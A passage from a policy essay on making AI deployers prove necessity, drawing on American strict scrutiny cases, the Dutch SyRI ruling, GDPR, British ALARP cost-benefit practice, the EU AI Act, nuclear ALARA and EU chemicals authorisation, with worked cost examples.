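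The government had to prove that filters would be less effective than the law. Pointing out that filters make mistakes was not enough, and the publishers did not have to prove that filters were better. The trial court had no figures on how often filters erred, which counted against the government. The available evidence favoured filters. One witness estimated that 40 per cent of the harmful material came from overseas, where the law could not reach it. A commission set up by Congress scored two kinds of filter at 7.4 and 6.5 for effectiveness, and two kinds of age check at 5.9 and 5.5.

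The government also objected that Congress could not make parents use filters. The Court answered that Congress could encourage them to, so an alternative can count even if it depends on other people's cooperation. The Court also said it was not enough for the law to add something to existing rules, because any restriction could pass that test. For the same reason, a deployer who shows that an agent improves on the deployer's old software has not yet shown that the agent is necessary.

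The vote was 5–4, and the Court only kept the law on hold until a trial. It wanted a trial partly because the facts were out of date. The trial court had made its findings in February 1999, and by 2004 the number of internet hosts had grown from about 37 million to 233 million. AI changes faster than that, so any approval based on a comparison of alternatives should expire.

### Necessity in European law

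European courts usually first check that a measure has a legitimate aim, then apply three tests. *Suitability* means that the measure helps achieve the aim. *Necessity* means that no less intrusive measure would achieve it as well. *Proportionality in the narrow sense* means that the benefit justifies the remaining harm. The check on the aim and these three tests are the four questions of a necessity burden. Under strict scrutiny, American courts have no separate balancing step, but they address the importance of the aim by requiring it to be "compelling".

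"Necessary" can be a weaker test than it sounds. Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, objected to a central register that held data on foreigners but not on Germans. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that "necessary" has one meaning throughout the EU. A central register could meet the test if it held only the data needed to apply residence law and if centralisation made that law more effective, so the authorities did not have to show that local registers were unworkable. But the court saw no need for named records to compile statistics, since anonymous data would do. AI deployers would welcome the "more effective" reading, because a more capable system nearly always makes something more effective.

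#### The SyRI judgment

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked records from tax, benefit and other agencies and flagged people for fraud investigation. Civil rights groups and a trade union challenged it. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that the system had a legitimate purpose and met a pressing need. The state estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, and nobody disputed the figures.

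The challengers proposed the simpler alternative of demanding better proof from people when they apply for benefits. The court said they had not supplied enough facts to show that this would make SyRI unnecessary. The Arkansas prison had to disprove the prisoner's alternatives, whereas the challengers in The Hague had to substantiate theirs. A drafter who borrows the European word "necessary" should therefore also state who has to prove what about alternatives.

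SyRI failed when the court weighed its benefits against the intrusion. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI used a "simple decision tree" but gave the judges no way to check this. The judges could not tell how the indicators had been validated, or whether the system, which the government had used only in so-called problem districts, treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand. The court concluded that it could not find the intrusion necessary and proportionate because the legislation was too opaque and unverifiable.

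A necessity burden should likewise exclude evidence that an official cannot check. A deployer may have good reason to keep a fraud-detection model secret from the public, but not from the official who has to approve it.

The court was much less strict about suitability, and held that the state did not have to establish SyRI's effectiveness in advance. Yet van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that SyRI apparently never had much success in uncovering fraud. They add that a court might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it. If the state had been required to prove that SyRI worked, it might have lost without any argument about secrecy.

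*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a stricter approach, in which a benefit that depends on an inference about people counts only as far as evidence supports the inference. For example, an employer whose model accurately predicts how long applicants will stay in a job could count that prediction as a benefit, but could not claim that the model helps it hire honest people.

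### How the wording of the purpose decides the result

Suppose a phone company wants to run a customer assistant on a frontier model and let it change customers' accounts. If the company states its purpose as answering billing questions, the alternatives include a better help page, a scripted menu, a smaller model that can only read accounts, and more clerks. It would have no alternatives to compare if it stated its purpose as offering the most capable assistant on the market.

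The wording of a purpose can also change which alternative looks best when nobody has worded it in bad faith. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with a general-purpose GPT-4 interface did better than the control group in practice sessions, but worse once they lost access to it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this. The general-purpose interface is suitable if the purpose is to help students complete exercises, but both the safeguarded version and no AI at all are better if the purpose is to help them learn mathematics.

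A purpose can also be too broad. "Improving customers' lives", like "prison safety", sounds important but gives no way to measure an alternative. A clever applicant would state a narrow purpose to rule out alternatives, then a broad one to argue that the residual risk is worth bearing.

Four drafting rules would prevent most of this:

1. The purpose must name a result for the people served, and must not mention a product, a technology or a level of capability.
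2. Any performance target must be a figure, not a ranking against competitors.
3. Each target must have a reason that would hold if the product did not exist. If the firm's present service misses the target, the firm must explain why it now needs to meet it.
4. The same wording must apply to all four questions, and the firm may not use the system for anything else without a new application.

Suppose the phone company's first draft of its purpose is "to provide customers with a market-leading AI assistant". The purpose may not name a technology or make a ranking against competitors, so only "to provide customers with" would remain.

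A better lawyer then writes "to resolve any billing question, in any of forty languages, within five seconds, at any hour". This names no product, but perhaps only a frontier model could do it. The official asks the company to justify each target. According to the company's records, 97 per cent of its customers write in two languages, and callers now wait six minutes, which the company has never treated as a failure. Many customers do call at night. The purpose is therefore revised to "to resolve billing questions in the customer's usual language, at any hour, within six minutes", with an arrangement for the 3 per cent who write in other languages. Under this wording, a smaller model backed by clerks can compete with the frontier model.

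If the company also wants the assistant to correct wrong bills, it has to include that in the purpose. The official can then compare giving the assistant direct access to accounts with having it queue corrections for a clerk to approve.

The rules work less well for new services, because a start-up has no existing service to compare with its targets. A limited trial could supply some evidence. Firms may also say that their real purpose is profit. Profit is a lawful motive, but accepting it as the purpose would make every cheaper option "necessary". It is better to leave profit out of the stated purpose and count cost when comparing the alternatives.

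### Setting the standard for an alternative

Suppose the phone company gets 20,000 billing questions a month. The frontier model resolves 92 per cent of them correctly, the smaller model 88 per cent and a scripted menu 60 per cent. Clerks resolve 95 per cent of the questions they receive, at $6 a question. If the company can tell which questions a system has failed to resolve, it can pass them to clerks.

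| Arrangement | Resolved correctly | Monthly cost of clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model that can change accounts, with clerks | 99.6% | $9,600 |
| Smaller model that can only read accounts, with clerks | 99.4% | $14,400 |
| Scripted menu, with clerks | 98.0% | $48,000 |
| Clerks only | 95.0% | $120,000 |

The models differ by four percentage points on their own, but by only 0.2 when clerks handle the cases the models fail. Officials should therefore compare whole arrangements, including the clerks, because comparing only the models exaggerates the need for the stronger one.

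#### Equally effective or merely adequate

If an alternative must be equally effective, the frontier model is necessary because of 40 questions a month. If an alternative need only be adequate, and the official sets the minimum at 95 per cent, each of the three alternatives is good enough to make the frontier model unnecessary. The American cases differ on how effective an alternative must be. In *Ashcroft* it had to be at least as effective, but in *Holt* the Court accepted photographs as an alternative because they would "largely solve" the problem.

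Requiring the alternative to perform equally well would be a bad rule for AI. The strongest model will come first on most measures, so each new release would count as necessary. Requiring only an adequate alternative would leave the official to decide how good a service people deserve, and some people would lose a better one. The "about as well" standard from the first section is a workable compromise if the regulator fixes a margin before seeing the results. The margin should reflect the consequences of the difference, since forty patients with missed tumours are a much greater loss than forty customers who have to ask about a bill again. With a margin of half a percentage point, the smaller model would count as doing about as well here, so the frontier model would not be necessary. The deployer should have to measure both options, since a list of the alternative's flaws does not show that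 it is worse.

#### Whether cost counts

Under the statute in *Holt*, a government may have to spend money to avoid burdening religion. Sotomayor accepted that limited resources matter in prisons, but not that cost alone is an absolute defence. Cost should probably count for more with private deployers, who cannot raise taxes to pay for a safer option. The smaller model would cost the phone company $4,800 more a month in clerks' time, before any saving on the model itself. Relying on clerks alone would cost $110,400 more, which is a much better reason for rejecting an alternative. The official still needs a way to decide how much a given reduction in risk is worth. The next section describes one that safety engineers have developed.

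#### Options without AI, and not deploying

The alternatives in *Holt* were all simple, including a comb. If only other AI systems counted as alternatives, a deployer could prove need by showing that its system outperforms a weaker model at a job that people already do well. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* reports an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those using language models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone.

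Not deploying the system always removes the system's own risk, so treating it as a sufficient alternative would defeat every application. The official should instead treat it as continuing the firm's present practice, and check whether that practice meets the stated purpose, as with any other option. If it does, the firm cannot show that it needs the system.

#### Whether the alternative must already exist

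The *Ashcroft* test was limited to "available, effective alternatives". Filters were already on the market, and the Arkansas prison already photographed prisoners whose appearance changed. For AI, a fair rule would treat an alternative as available if the deployer could buy it, or set it up with ordinary effort, before the planned launch. A safer model that may appear next year should not block a deployment today, though it is a reason to review the deployment next year. A firm that develops its own model could make alternatives unavailable by declining to offer them, so any version it could produce by switching features off should also count as available.

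### Whether a strict test amounts to a ban

The legal scholar Adam Winkler tested the saying that strict scrutiny is "fatal in fact" by counting published federal decisions from 1990 to 2003. He reported in 2006 that the challenged law survived in 30 per cent of them. The rate was 22 per cent in free speech cases and 59 per cent in religious liberty cases.

A strict test is thus not automatically a ban, though most governments that had to meet it failed. The figures are a poor guide to how many AI deployers would pass, because people sue over laws that look hard to defend, while an application process would also include the easy cases. Winkler's count also predates *Holt*, in which the Court told judges to stop accepting prison officials' claims without evidence, so the pass rate in religious liberty cases may have fallen since.

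A court that expects a strict test to be fatal to a law may apply a more lenient one. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Texas law that made pornographic websites check visitors' ages. It reasoned that strict scrutiny works only if it is "almost always fatal in fact", and it applied a more lenient test because it did not want to endanger widely accepted age checks. The majority distinguished *Ashcroft* (2004) as a case about a law that banned adults as well as children from seeing the material. Technology had also changed since then. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that *Ashcroft* compared filters with the age checks of the time.

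Officials applying a necessity burden would probably react as the majority did. If they thought that applying the test meant refusing the applicant, they would find reasons why useful systems fell outside it, and the burden would apply mainly to firms with poor lawyers. Officials are more likely to apply the test to all the systems it was meant to cover if a well-prepared applicant can pass it.

### Whether a test for governments can bind firms

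These tests protect individuals from the state. The prisoner could not leave, and the web publishers faced prison if they misjudged the law. A necessity burden would reverse this by making a private firm justify itself to the state. The publishers in *Ashcroft* were mostly in the position of today's deployers, and a firm whose chatbot produces protected speech could use the same test to challenge the burden. The SyRI judgment also relied on a duty that no company has. De Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* explains that the Netherlands has a special responsibility when it applies new technologies because it is a party to the Convention.

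The analogy is therefore weak if the test exists because governments are dangerous, but stronger if it exists because someone is imposing a harm on people who have not agreed to it, since a firm can do that too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* reasons similarly from a 2017 privacy ruling by India's Supreme Court. It holds that private services should also have to justify their inferences about people when the services affect those people's rights or opportunities, but accepts that firms and governments need not have identical legal duties.

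European data protection law already applies necessity tests to private firms. Five of the GDPR's six lawful grounds for using personal data require that the use be "necessary" for something. Under Article 35, an organisation planning a use that is likely to be high-risk must first assess the impact of that use, including whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. So the claim that only governments can be held to such a test is wrong, at least in Europe.

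But the GDPR does not reverse the default. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) adopts a distinction between the right to privacy, which forbids intrusions unless an exception applies, and data protection law, which in principle allows the use of data on certain conditions. The firm writes its own Article 35 assessment and has to consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain after its safeguards. It must be able to justify itself if the regulator asks, but the regulator usually doesn't ask before launch. A firm can also avoid the question of necessity by getting users' consent, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many people click "I agree" to anything. Users should not be able to waive a necessity burden when the risk falls on others.

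Little is known about how well firms assess necessity, because the GDPR does not oblige them to publish the results. In the SyRI case, the government had assessed the legislation as a whole before the GDPR applied, but it had not assessed any of the five known projects under it and could not explain to the court why. In October 2023, Britain's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot before launching it. Snap redid the assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024, when the chatbot had been in use for more than a year.

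## Deciding how much risk reduction is enough

If the phone company in the last section replaced its frontier model with a smaller one that can only read accounts, it would have to spend $4,800 a month more on clerks. To decide whether that is too much to ask, an official needs a standard for how much a company should spend to reduce a given risk. British safety law provides one in its duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

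### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 decision of the English Court of Appeal. Edwards, a miner, died when the supports of a mine roadway failed. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. According to a safety-law blog's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010), the deciding point was that only some roadways needed shoring up. The Board had costed far more work than the law required. A deployer makes the same mistake if it rejects human approval of an AI agent's actions because clerks could not check them all, when only the payments need checking.

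Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safeguard only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner has the burden of persuasion, and cannot meet it by showing that the expense and effort slightly outweigh the risk.

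SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. But section 40 of that Act also makes the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, bases its practice on Asquith's words.

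As a formula, a firm may leave a safeguard out only if

C > F × V

where C is the cost of the safeguard, V is the value of the harm it would prevent, and F is the "disproportion factor". UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, has F varying upwards from 1. With F at 1, this is Learned Hand's formula from the first section. A factor of 10 would make it a fault to leave the spending ceiling off the ledger agent if the chance of a runaway loop was above 0.1 per cent, instead of 1 per cent.

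Inspectors seldom calculate any of this. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells them to start by comparing the firm's safeguards with recognised good practice. A firm that departs from good practice must show that its own measures control the risk at least as well. Some technologies, including most uses of AI agents, are too new to have good practice of their own. In those cases, the firm follows whatever existing practice fits, then considers each further measure and adopts it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

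HSE also warns inspectors not to assume that a standard is reasonably practicable for everyone just because a few firms have adopted it. That is more lenient than *Holt*, where the prison had to give reasons for differing from most other prisons.

### Risks that no benefit can justify

Some risks are too high to accept, no matter how much it would cost to reduce them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore sorts risks into three bands by a given person's yearly chance of dying from them.

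| Band | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The firm must reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, but the firm must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

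The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services, so nearly all required risk reduction comes from the duty to keep reducing tolerable risks. HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on their dangers, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, and nobody has made a comparable decision about frontier AI.

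Public feeling can also lead a government to regulate an activity more strictly than the measured risk alone would warrant. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing providers of certain adventure activities, although the historic death rate was low and licensing was normally for things like explosives and nuclear plants. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that people expect from those who look after the young. For similar reasons, a legislature could require a licence for a companion chatbot for children.

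Under ALARP, a firm in the tolerable band has to justify not reducing the risk further, but it doesn't have to justify the activity itself, as it would under a necessity burden. HSE lists "personal convenience" among the benefits for which people tolerate risk, so a deployer could satisfy ALARP with an agent that nobody needs.

British rules on hazardous substances come closer to a test of need. An employer must first try to prevent exposure by doing without the substance or substituting a safer one. It may turn to ventilation and other controls only if that is not reasonably practicable, and protective equipment comes last. For the ledger agent, the same order would require the company to consider removing write access before proposing to monitor its use.

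### Putting a price on harm

HSE converts both costs and deaths to money so that it can compare them. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 as the cost to society of a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers lost output, health care, administration and similar costs.

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public. The factor rises with the risk, so a firm must spend more per life saved when people are in greater danger.

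In its guide for new inspectors, HSE calls it obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. At the current value, preventing 150 deaths is worth about £340 million. If a safeguard is required until its cost exceeds 10 times its benefit, the £1 million must be spent as long as it removes at least a 1 in 3,400 chance of the explosion. If it removes less than that, the spending is no longer obviously proportionate.

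The phone company's extra $4,800 a month is $57,600 a year. With a factor of 2, the company may reject the smaller model only if switching would prevent less than $28,800 of expected harm a year. With a factor of 10, that threshold falls to $5,760. The company can estimate the harm from its own records, because wrong changes to customers' accounts happen often enough to count.

HSE does not let a calculation like this decide a case alone, and a firm cannot use one to justify doing less than established good practice. HSE expects firms to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly if they are using the calculation to reject a safeguard.

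### An invented $10 billion example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs an agent with wide access to payment systems, and that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $500,000 a year, so if the company must spend up to 10 times the expected saving, it must install the safeguard at any cost up to $5 million a year. If the chance of failure is really 1 in 1,000, that limit rises to $50 million a year.

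| Yearly chance of the failure | Most the company must spend, factor of 2 | Most the company must spend, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Lawyers could argue about whether the factor should be 2 or 10, which changes the answer fivefold. But two competent experts could easily differ a hundredfold about the probability of failure, since nobody has observed such a failure. The assumption that the safeguard halves that probability is also a guess.

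The official can instead work backwards from the safeguard's cost. If it costs $20 million a year and the factor is 10, the company must install it when the annual chance of failure is above 1 in 2,500. The official then has to decide only whether the chance is above that threshold. The company still can't show from experience that the chance is lower, because by the 3/n rule from the second section it would need about 7,500 independent years of operation without a failure.

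*Edwards* allows a decision despite the uncertainty because it requires the owner to show the gross disproportion. If the evidence is consistent with chances both above and below 1 in 2,500, the company loses and installs the safeguard. That rule is workable for one safeguard, but applying it to every suggested safeguard would commit the company to spending on any danger it could not disprove.

A regulator can prevent this by setting the probability to use for each class of system until better evidence arrives. This also limits the total a company must spend, because each required safeguard may cost at most F times the loss it prevents, and all the safeguards together cannot prevent more than the whole expected loss. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an F of 10, the company would never have to spend more than a total of $10 million a year, however many safeguards people proposed.

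### ALARP for AI systems

Engineers can already apply the method to AI systems whose failures they can count. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by HSE staff, compares three ways of reading X-rays of welds. An inspector can examine every image, at a cost of £350 each. A neural network can do the job alone. In a hybrid arrangement, the inspector examines only the welds in which the network has found a crack or a lack of penetration, the most serious defects.

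They define the risk of using a model as its expected cost: the probability of each true state of the weld, times the probability of each output in that state, times the cost of acting on that output. On 246 test images, the network passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. Under their assumptions, an unrepaired crack costs about £49,000 on average. Compared with the inspector, the hybrid saves about £300 on each sound weld but costs about £2,100 more on each cracked one. If cracks were the only defect, the hybrid would be better only when more than 87.2 per cent of the welds were sound.

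The comparison assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which is unrealistic but holds the network to the hardest possible standard. Choosing the lowest expected cost also amounts to applying a factor of 1 to failures. If failures counted three times, as they might where workers are at risk, the share of sound welds would have to exceed about 95 per cent. Even so, a necessity burden needs this kind of comparison, because it includes the option without AI and its result depends on where the firm means to use the system.

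Deciding this is much harder for frontier models, because there is no test set of catastrophes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. It suggests applying ALARP, under which the risk's owner might still deploy if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

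If V is infinite, so is F × V, and no cost is ever grossly disproportionate to it. The owner would have to adopt every safeguard that has any effect, including not deploying. Applying ALARP therefore requires a finite figure for the loss. HSE's value for a death, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about £18 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of everyone dying would then have an expected cost of £18 billion a year, and with a factor of 10 a developer would have to spend up to £90 billion a year to halve it. HSE derived its value from ordinary workplace accidents, so the result deserves little confidence. Still, it suggests that for the worst risks the formula will nearly always require the safeguard, so comparing costs will rarely change the decision.

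Under a risk threshold, such as those of Wasil and colleagues in the first section, nobody has to put a price on the loss, because a developer must stay below the limit whatever that costs. But the threshold gives a developer just under it no reason to add even a cheap safeguard, and the regulator still has to know the probability of the loss. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), propose that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than the chance that it will cause a disaster.

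HSE's bands combine a limit with a continuing duty to reduce risk below it, and a necessity burden could do the same. For catastrophic harms, the limit would be a capability threshold. Below it, the deployer would have to adopt each less risky alternative unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, calculated with probabilities the regulator had fixed for that class of system.

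### The EU's choice of words

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, with no allowance for cost. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the phrase to EU rules on medical devices. Those rules define it so that a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the ratio of benefit to risk. The Commission's proposal left out that definition.

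Medical device makers had already had trouble with the requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible". The international standard for managing device risks once treated the phrase as much the same as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The European Commission objected in 2010, and the European version of the standard then told makers to reduce every risk as far as possible without regard to economic considerations. An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew when a risk had been reduced enough. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost-benefit analyses in a separate document, so makers still weighed costs but regulators could no longer see them do it.

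Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a test of reasonableness is easier to apply and more trustworthy, because a firm allowed to consider cost openly has to explain where it stopped reducing risk and why. They favoured the European Parliament's 2023 amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. They would take the meaning of "reasonable" from negligence law and medical device regulation rather than simply adopt ALARP, and they want regulators and the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable.

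The Act as adopted in 2024 can be read either way. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", and that providers eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Taken alone, this wording is close to the Commission's original text. But Article 9(3) limits the requirements to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information, and Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance in implementing the measures.

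Suppose a hospital supplier could remove one false alarm in a million by doubling the price of its system. A strict reader of Article 9(5) would require the change because it is technically feasible, while a reader who starts from Article 9(3) would ask whether it is reasonable. The strict reading also goes further than a necessity burden, because building a less capable system is nearly always technically feasible, even if that system does the job badly. Article 9 doesn't mention gross disproportion or any other measure of how much cost is too much, so the technical standards written under the Act will have to supply one. If they don't, providers will probably weigh the costs in private, as device makers did.

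### The American retreat from ALARA

The International Commission on Radiological Protection set out the three principles of radiation protection in 1977. A practice that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm (justification). Those who run it must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account (optimisation, or ALARA). No individual's dose may exceed a fixed limit.

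ALARA depends on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, even at the lowest doses. Halving a tiny dose therefore halves the risk and is worth something. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that at low doses, cancers caused by radiation are hard to distinguish from those with other causes. The duty to reduce low doses therefore rests on extrapolation, much as a duty to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe would.

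In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the model and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order says that they "produce irrational results", such as making plants protect people against radiation below natural levels. The Department of Energy acted before the NRC did. *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the department had cut mentions of ALARA by March 2026, and *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported that it had stopped using the principle by July.

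The NRC (2026) announced its own proposal on 1 July. It would remove ALARA from the regulations and replace it with a "graded approach", in which set precautions apply as doses approach the limits. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The NRC was still preparing to make the change at the end of August (Brumfiel, 2026).

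The NRC proposal would keep the main dose limits, but it would let workers exceed certain annual limits if they stay within multi-year ones. It would also allow case-by-case variances from the dose limits for the public. These changes go beyond the account of the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who says that the dose limits are not changing and that the proposal only removes ambiguity.

Critics of ALARA say that it pushes costs up without limit. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), Jack Devanney argues that if "reasonable" means whatever the industry can afford, then any invention that makes nuclear power cheaper lets the regulator demand more protection until the saving is gone. The same could happen with AI, where costs fall quickly and a regulator could treat each saving as money for safeguards.

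Defenders can reply that "reasonably" already allows for cost. Since 1975, the NRC's design rules for reactor releases have valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000 (a person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten). The rules don't require a safeguard that costs more than that per person-rem, however rich the operator is. A fixed price caps the total, as in the $10 billion example. The problem Devanney describes arises when an inspector can decide anew what is reasonable, and the NRC does complain that its present standards are subjective and open to inconsistent enforcement.

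The evidence on cost is mixed. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is less than one would expect if ALARA had been driving costs up without limit. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* adds that operators could keep their existing programmes. But the estimate leaves out effects that the NRC could not quantify, and Nieh expects the main benefit to go to companies designing new, smaller reactors.

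The defenders have a stronger case on the science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the fundamental science behind the linear model while proposing to drop the principle built on it. If every dose carries some risk, doses below a fixed limit do too, but the limit alone gives operators no duty to reduce them, even when that would be cheap.

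An AI rule can still require cheap risk reductions and address the complaint about cost, but it would need a published price for harm, a published factor, and a level of risk below which the deployer doesn't have to do anything more. ALARA lasted about fifty years in the United States, and the official case against it now is largely that nobody could say when an operator had done enough.

### Justification

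The American dispute is about optimisation. Justification is a separate requirement, and of the three principles it is the closest to a burden of proving necessity. From the 1920s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers their feet inside new shoes. A shop could have satisfied optimisation by adding shielding and shortening the exposure, but the machine would still have failed justification, because customers can check the fit by walking around in the shoes.

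A 2013 Euratom directive requires European member states to ensure that new types of practice are justified before anyone adopts them. It also bans outright the deliberate addition of radioactive substances to toys, cosmetics, food and personal ornaments. In Britain, ministers decide whether a whole class of practice is justified. In 2010 they found two new nuclear reactor designs justified, so operators did not have to prove the case again for each site.

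Deciding on AI deployments by class would save a lot of work. A regulator could decide once whether agents should be able to move customers' money without approval, and a bank would then only have to show that its own agent met the terms of that decision. But a class broad enough to be useful will include some deployments that nobody needs.

Justification is also easier to prove than necessity. The International Commission on Radiological Protection asks only that the net benefit be positive, and regards searching for the best available alternative as beyond the responsibility of radiation authorities. A practice can therefore be justified even when a safer one would work equally well.

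Medicine is the exception, because the same directive requires those who justify a medical exposure to consider other techniques that have the same objective but involve less radiation or none. A doctor who wants a CT scan of a child with suspected appendicitis has to consider whether ultrasound would be enough for a diagnosis. The doctor can usually name the purpose, compare the alternatives and weigh the remaining risk for that patient within minutes, because the profession already has guidelines on which scan suits which complaint. Deployers of AI have no such guidelines yet, so the early applications under a necessity burden would be slow and expensive. The regulator would need to publish its reasons so that later applicants could rely on them.

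## How existing rules that demand proof of need have worked

Four other schemes have required proof of need, but without guidelines like those doctors have for scans. The EU applies one to hazardous chemicals, and US states apply another to hospitals. The US federal government has tried requiring such proof for risky pathogen research and for its own use of AI.

| Scheme | What the applicant must show | Who decides | In the meantime |
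|---|---|---|---|
| EU chemicals authorisation | Benefits outweigh risks, and no suitable alternative exists | The European Commission, with the member states | Use continues if the firm applied in time |
| US certificate of need | The area needs the new facility or equipment | A state health planning agency | The project waits |
| US pathogen research review, 2017 | Among other things, no equally effective and less risky method exists | The funding agency, after a departmental review | The project waits for its funding |
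| US agencies' own AI, 2024 | Benefits outweigh risks, and AI suits the task better than other means | The agency itself | Existing uses could continue under an extension |

### Hazardous chemicals in the EU

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, applies its strictest controls to "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer. The Commission puts some on an authorisation list and gives each a "sunset date", after which a firm needs authorisation to use it. If the substance has a safe level of exposure, the firm can get authorisation by showing that it adequately controls the risk. Otherwise it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative substance or technology exists.

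That second route covers the last two of the four questions in a necessity burden. The firm files a safety report, an analysis of alternatives and usually a socio-economic analysis. Two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) give opinions, the Commission drafts a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it.

#### The approval record

By December 2020, 346 applicants had filed 213 applications covering 340 uses, and the Commission had made 288 decisions, according to ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021). Doyle's *Authorisation and Restrictions* (2025) gives the latest count as 585 uses, including requests for renewal.

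The EU rarely refuses applications to use dangerous chemicals. According to the European Ombudsman's June 2025 *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, the Commission said that the expert committees had given positive opinions on almost all applications so far. To show that it was willing to refuse, the Commission named seven cases in which it had proposed to do so, though in two of them the applicant withdrew first. A book chapter, *The status of socio-economic analysis in the authorisation and restriction dossiers*, found that almost all applications succeeded even though ECHA's own economic committee had identified major flaws in them.

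Decisions are also slow. The Commission has three months to draft one after receiving the committees' opinions, but it took 14.5 months on average, and talks among the member states added months or years. A firm that applied on time can keep using the substance while it waits, without the conditions that an authorisation would impose. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some firms were filing incomplete applications to take advantage of this, because the first check covered only whether "all the boxes have been ticked". An application costs about €200,000 per use, which may be little compared with the value of several more years of production.

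#### What the courts changed

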